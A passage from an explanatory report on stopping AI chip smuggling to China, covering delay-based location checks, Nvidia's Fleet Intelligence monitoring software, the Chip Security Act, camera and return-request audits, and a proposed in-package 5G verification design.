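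A landmark server in Lang Son that required a reply within 1 millisecond would accept only chips within 100 kilometres, which rules out Nanning. But a chip moved 20 kilometres, just across the border, would reply only 0.2 milliseconds later, and ordinary network variation could easily hide that delay. BIS would have to inspect sites this close to China or refuse to license them. The smuggler would need a suitable data centre in the narrow strip on the Chinese side, which limits how many chips could go there.

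### What an operator can fake

The operator controls the servers and cables around a chip, so it can delay a reply or send it by a roundabout route. Either makes the chip seem farther away, which doesn't help an operator that has to prove the chip is still in Malaysia. To make the chip seem nearer than the formula allows, the operator would have to send a signal faster than light.

Ordinary internet routes are so indirect that a reply taking 10 milliseconds often comes from only a few hundred kilometres away. A checker who relies on that pattern could mistake a smuggled chip 900 kilometres away, on a straight private cable, for a local one. Avellar and Grunewald warn about this use of private fibre. The formula avoids the mistake by assuming a straight, fast line, but this leaves a larger area where the chip could be.

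The location check also depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone copied the key to a small computer in Johor, that computer could respond within a millisecond while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The key has to be in the same package as the processor, because a smuggler could detach a separate security module and leave it in Malaysia.

Getting a key out of a modern chip takes a specialised laboratory, and each chip has a different key. But at November 2026 prices a smuggler could gain up to $280,000 per B300 chip, so even an expensive attack might be profitable if it worked reliably. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny physical differences instead of stored keys. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips correctly, though only in small tests.

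The landmark servers also need protection. An attacker who took one over could report any reply time, so a checker should compare results from several servers.

### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that data centre operators could choose to install. The software was mainly for maintenance and tracked power use, temperature and errors. Wccftech reported that it could also indicate the country where a chip was running, and that Nvidia had already demonstrated this feature in private. Nvidia stressed in the announcement that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. It had commercial reasons to reassure customers, because Chinese regulators had summoned it that July over alleged security risks in its H20 chip.

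The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, came out in May 2026 and is free. A small program on each server sends data from the chips to Nvidia. Nvidia says the newer chips also sign a record of their firmware, the basic software built into them, which Nvidia compares with the expected version every day or on request. This check, called attestation, can prove that a chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not where it is. The service estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

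TechSpot considered the software unlikely to be a meaningful check on smuggling because a smuggler would not volunteer to use it. While it was voluntary, a missing report did not suggest smuggling, since most honest customers sent no reports either. If every customer had to use it, a chip that never reported would need an explanation.

Nvidia has moved in steps towards requiring monitoring. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud companies in the region had to join the monitoring programme to become official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no start date.

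The software covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the number Nvidia expected to sell in 2025 alone. When the requirement takes effect, it will not apply to universities, resellers or companies that buy servers for their own use. A front company could avoid it by claiming to be one of these. The customer also runs the software and uses it to prepare evidence for BIS audits, so BIS might not learn that a chip is missing until it asks for that evidence.

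A legal requirement could cover every buyer and carry penalties. Nvidia's main way to punish a customer is to stop supplying it, which costs Nvidia sales and matters little to a front company that already has its order.

### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025 with seven cosponsors, including Bill Foster, a Democrat and physicist who once designed chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

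That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's own representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) takes the account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia never put that assurance in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision in November to require location software makes Foster's account easier to believe.

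In July, *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would probably include the Act. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so smaller measures are often attached to it to help them pass. On 3 December, shortly before Jensen Huang's public hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

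By 9 December the Act was in the House's final version of the defence bill, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass the bill within days. The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill.

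The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for exported AI chips using "feasible and appropriate" techniques, which leaves the department a wide choice. The draft that Newsroom America describes would allow facility inspections, company statements or timed signals from the chips, and Faisal mentions inventory monitoring as an alternative to tracking. A company statement is hardly better than an end-user certificate, so the Act's effect on smuggling will depend mostly on which methods the department chooses and whether it accepts the weaker ones for high-risk buyers.

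### Cameras, walkthroughs and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald compare delay checks with three other ways to check chips without sending an inspector.

| Check | What the owner has to do | Main weakness | Their rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | Keep the chip connected | Chips in transit or storage can't reply | High |
| Random return request | Post a chosen chip to a US office | Needs a register of owners | High |
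| Fixed cameras | Let auditors watch the servers | Fake video | Medium |
| Live video walkthrough | Carry a camera where the auditor says | Fake video and staged rooms | Medium |

Nuclear inspectors have used fixed cameras for decades. In a data centre, each camera would carry a digital certificate to show that its pictures came from that device. At least one other camera would keep it in view and film anyone who tampered with it. A laser scanner could watch the same area, so a cheat would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once. Obtaining suitable cameras is difficult because the International Atomic Energy Agency's models are not on general sale, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the closest commercial model they found records its location and the time.

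In a live walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows the auditor's instructions, such as opening a particular rack, reading out serial numbers or holding up a code the auditor has just made up. Unexpected requests make it harder to play a recording or generate a convincing fake with AI. A walkthrough costs little and works in buildings without fixed cameras. But a picture of a serial number doesn't prove which country the server is in, so the auditor should ask for one continuous shot from the street to the rack.

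In a return request, which needs no video, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips through a carrier such as FedEx or DHL to an American embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check and return them. The deadline is meant to be too short for an owner to bring a chip back from China, though someone could fly one from Guangzhou to Kuala Lumpur in about four hours. The carrier's record of where it collected the parcel would make this harder.

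Data centres already replace faulty chips, so removing one is routine. At an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s, staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS could also lend owners a chip while it examined theirs.

Requests on this scale can expose large losses. Nvidia could not at first account for 37% of Megaspeed's imports. If the same share of a company's chips had gone to China, ten random requests would have a 99% chance of hitting at least one of them. Small losses are as hard to find this way as they are by inspecting a sample. To detect 50 chips missing from 5,000, BIS would have to call in about 300, which is 13 times the number that normally need replacing in a year. A delay check can test all 5,000 every day for almost no money, so return requests are more useful as an occasional test of whether the delay check results are genuine.

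BIS also can't send a request unless it knows who owns the chip, so it would first need ownership reports like those Grunewald and Fist propose.

### A 5G radio inside the chip

Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, propose a much stricter form of delay check. They start from the objection that the operator of a data centre controls too much. It can remove monitoring software such as Nvidia's, and in an ordinary delay check the reply passes through the operator's server and the public internet. Both add delays that vary from one reply to the next. The checker has to set a time limit that the slower honest replies can meet, and a smuggler with a fast connection can use the spare time to hide a longer distance:

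hidden distance = signal speed × (time limit − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

Each millisecond of spare time can hide about 100 kilometres of fibre.

One proposal would put a 5G radio, a secret key and a switch that can stop the processor inside the chip's package. A licensed phone company would run a private 5G network at each approved site, and the checker would compare the mast the chip reports using with the phone company's records. To pass the check, a smuggler in China would have to send the chip's signals over fibre to the approved mast, and the extra distance would add a measurable delay.

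Rajaraman and colleagues simulated 20 versions of the radio link, with 1,000 checks each, but have not built the system. With ordinary 5G, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the time limit was 39 milliseconds. Their low-delay settings reduced it to 2.6 milliseconds, which could still hide about 260 kilometres of extra distance to the chip.

| Length of the smuggler's fibre link | Replies rejected with ordinary 5G | Replies rejected with the proposed system |
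|---|---|---|
| None (honest chip) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 0.1% | 99% |
| 500 km | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 km | 0.4% | 100% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

The system also counts late replies and flags a chip that has nine or more in its last 1,000 checks. In the simulation, this rule flagged every chip 100 kilometres from its registered site, 14 of 20 at 50 kilometres, and none of those still at their registered sites. A chip moved from Lang Son to Nanning would probably be flagged within a few dozen checks, but one moved 20 kilometres across the border might still go undetected.

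A chip that passes a check gets permission to run for a short time. If it misses the next check, it stops until it passes again. An earlier design permanently locked a chip after one failure, which would have disabled 11 of the 20 honest chips in the simulation.

The simulated network had a single chip 300 metres from the mast, a clear line of sight and no other traffic. A real site might have thousands of chips, and Rajaraman and colleagues did not test how many one mast could check. They also did not simulate the comparison with the phone company's records. The design needs new hardware, so it would not work on chips that already exist. It is best read as evidence that much tighter limits are possible in principle for a future generation of chips.

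### Objections to location checks

Many customers don't want a supplier or a foreign government to know what their computers are doing. A delay check alone reveals only the chip's identity, the time, and a position accurate to tens of kilometres at best. It needs no information about the customer's models or data. Fleet Intelligence raises a stronger privacy objection because it collects detailed figures on how heavily the chips are working. Nvidia publishes the data-collection program's code so that customers can see what it sends.

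Security specialists worry that any new function gives attackers another way in. Designers can limit this risk by restricting the new function to signing a number, so that a successful attack produces a false location and not a stolen model. Systems that can switch a chip off are far riskier, because a flaw in the 5G design or even a broken mast could stop an honest company's data centre. Ansari argues that the hardware has to reveal tampering by the owner but doesn't have to prevent it, which is the standard that nuclear inspectors apply.

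The direct costs look small. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to write the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5million a year to run the landmark servers. Even the higher figure is about $2 for each of the six million chips Nvidia expected to sell in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the law would cost the government about $12 million through 2031.

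Honest buyers may care more about delay and paperwork. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, complained that customers who had already passed every check now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was talking mainly about the November licence rules. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would gladly promise to use Nvidia's software if that helped customers get approval. Location checks could reduce the burden on these buyers if BIS accepted them in place of slower checks.

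A more serious problem is that a chip can't reply when it is off or disconnected. Smugglers can keep their chips offline permanently, but some honest owners also keep spare servers in boxes or run secure sites with no outside connection. A rule would have to set deadlines, such as 60 days from delivery to the first reply, and call for an inspection or the chip's return when an owner misses one. A missed deadline would come too late to recover chips that left in the first week, but it could warn officials to stop the next delivery to the same buyer.

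Older chips are the hardest to cover. Nvidia's attestation works on Blackwell and Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. This looks more like a choice about what to support than a physical limit, because researchers have already built a simple delay check for the H100. A firmware update could add the check to many chips already in use, but only if their owners install it, and buyers of smuggled servers in China have no reason to. Location checks therefore can't recover computing power that has already been smuggled. They could have covered a good part of the recent smuggling, though, since Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

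### Which kinds of diversion the checks would catch

Location checks would work best against servers that a buyer installs for an inspection and then ships to China. The Information described this method in its report on DeepSeek. The chips in those servers would have replied from the right place for a few weeks and then stopped, and the seller could have known within a day. The replica servers in the Super Micro case had no working chips, so they could not have replied.

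Remotely checking 320 chips at each of 50 small companies costs about the same as checking 16,000 at one, so the size of an order makes almost no difference, unlike with inspections. If the chips of several supposedly unrelated buyers all stopped responding in the same week, investigators would also have a reason to look for a link between the buyers.

| Form of diversion | What a mandatory delay check would show |
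|---|---|
| Servers moved to China after installation | Late replies or none |
| Replicas in place of real servers | No replies |
| Servers diverted on the way to the buyer | Nothing until the first reply is overdue |
| Chips bought in the United States and exported under false labels | Depends on whether domestic buyers have to take part |
| Licensed H200s passed to a military user in China | Little, if the new site is in the same city |
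| Purchase by a company with a hidden Chinese parent | Nothing wrong |
| Remote use by a concealed Chinese customer | Nothing wrong |

The fourth row matters because the Chip Security Act covers exported chips. Alan Hao Hsu told Lenovo that his first order was for an American end user, so on paper there was no export to check. Nvidia could turn on the location function in every chip it makes, but someone would still have to investigate why baseboards sold in Texas had never responded to a location check.

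In the last two rows, the chips are at the locations listed in their paperwork. The 2,300 Blackwells that INF Tech rents in Jakarta would pass every delay check, because the check measures the distance to the chip, not to the engineer using it. Finding a concealed customer still depends on what the operator knows about its tenants, and better location data would not add to that knowledge.
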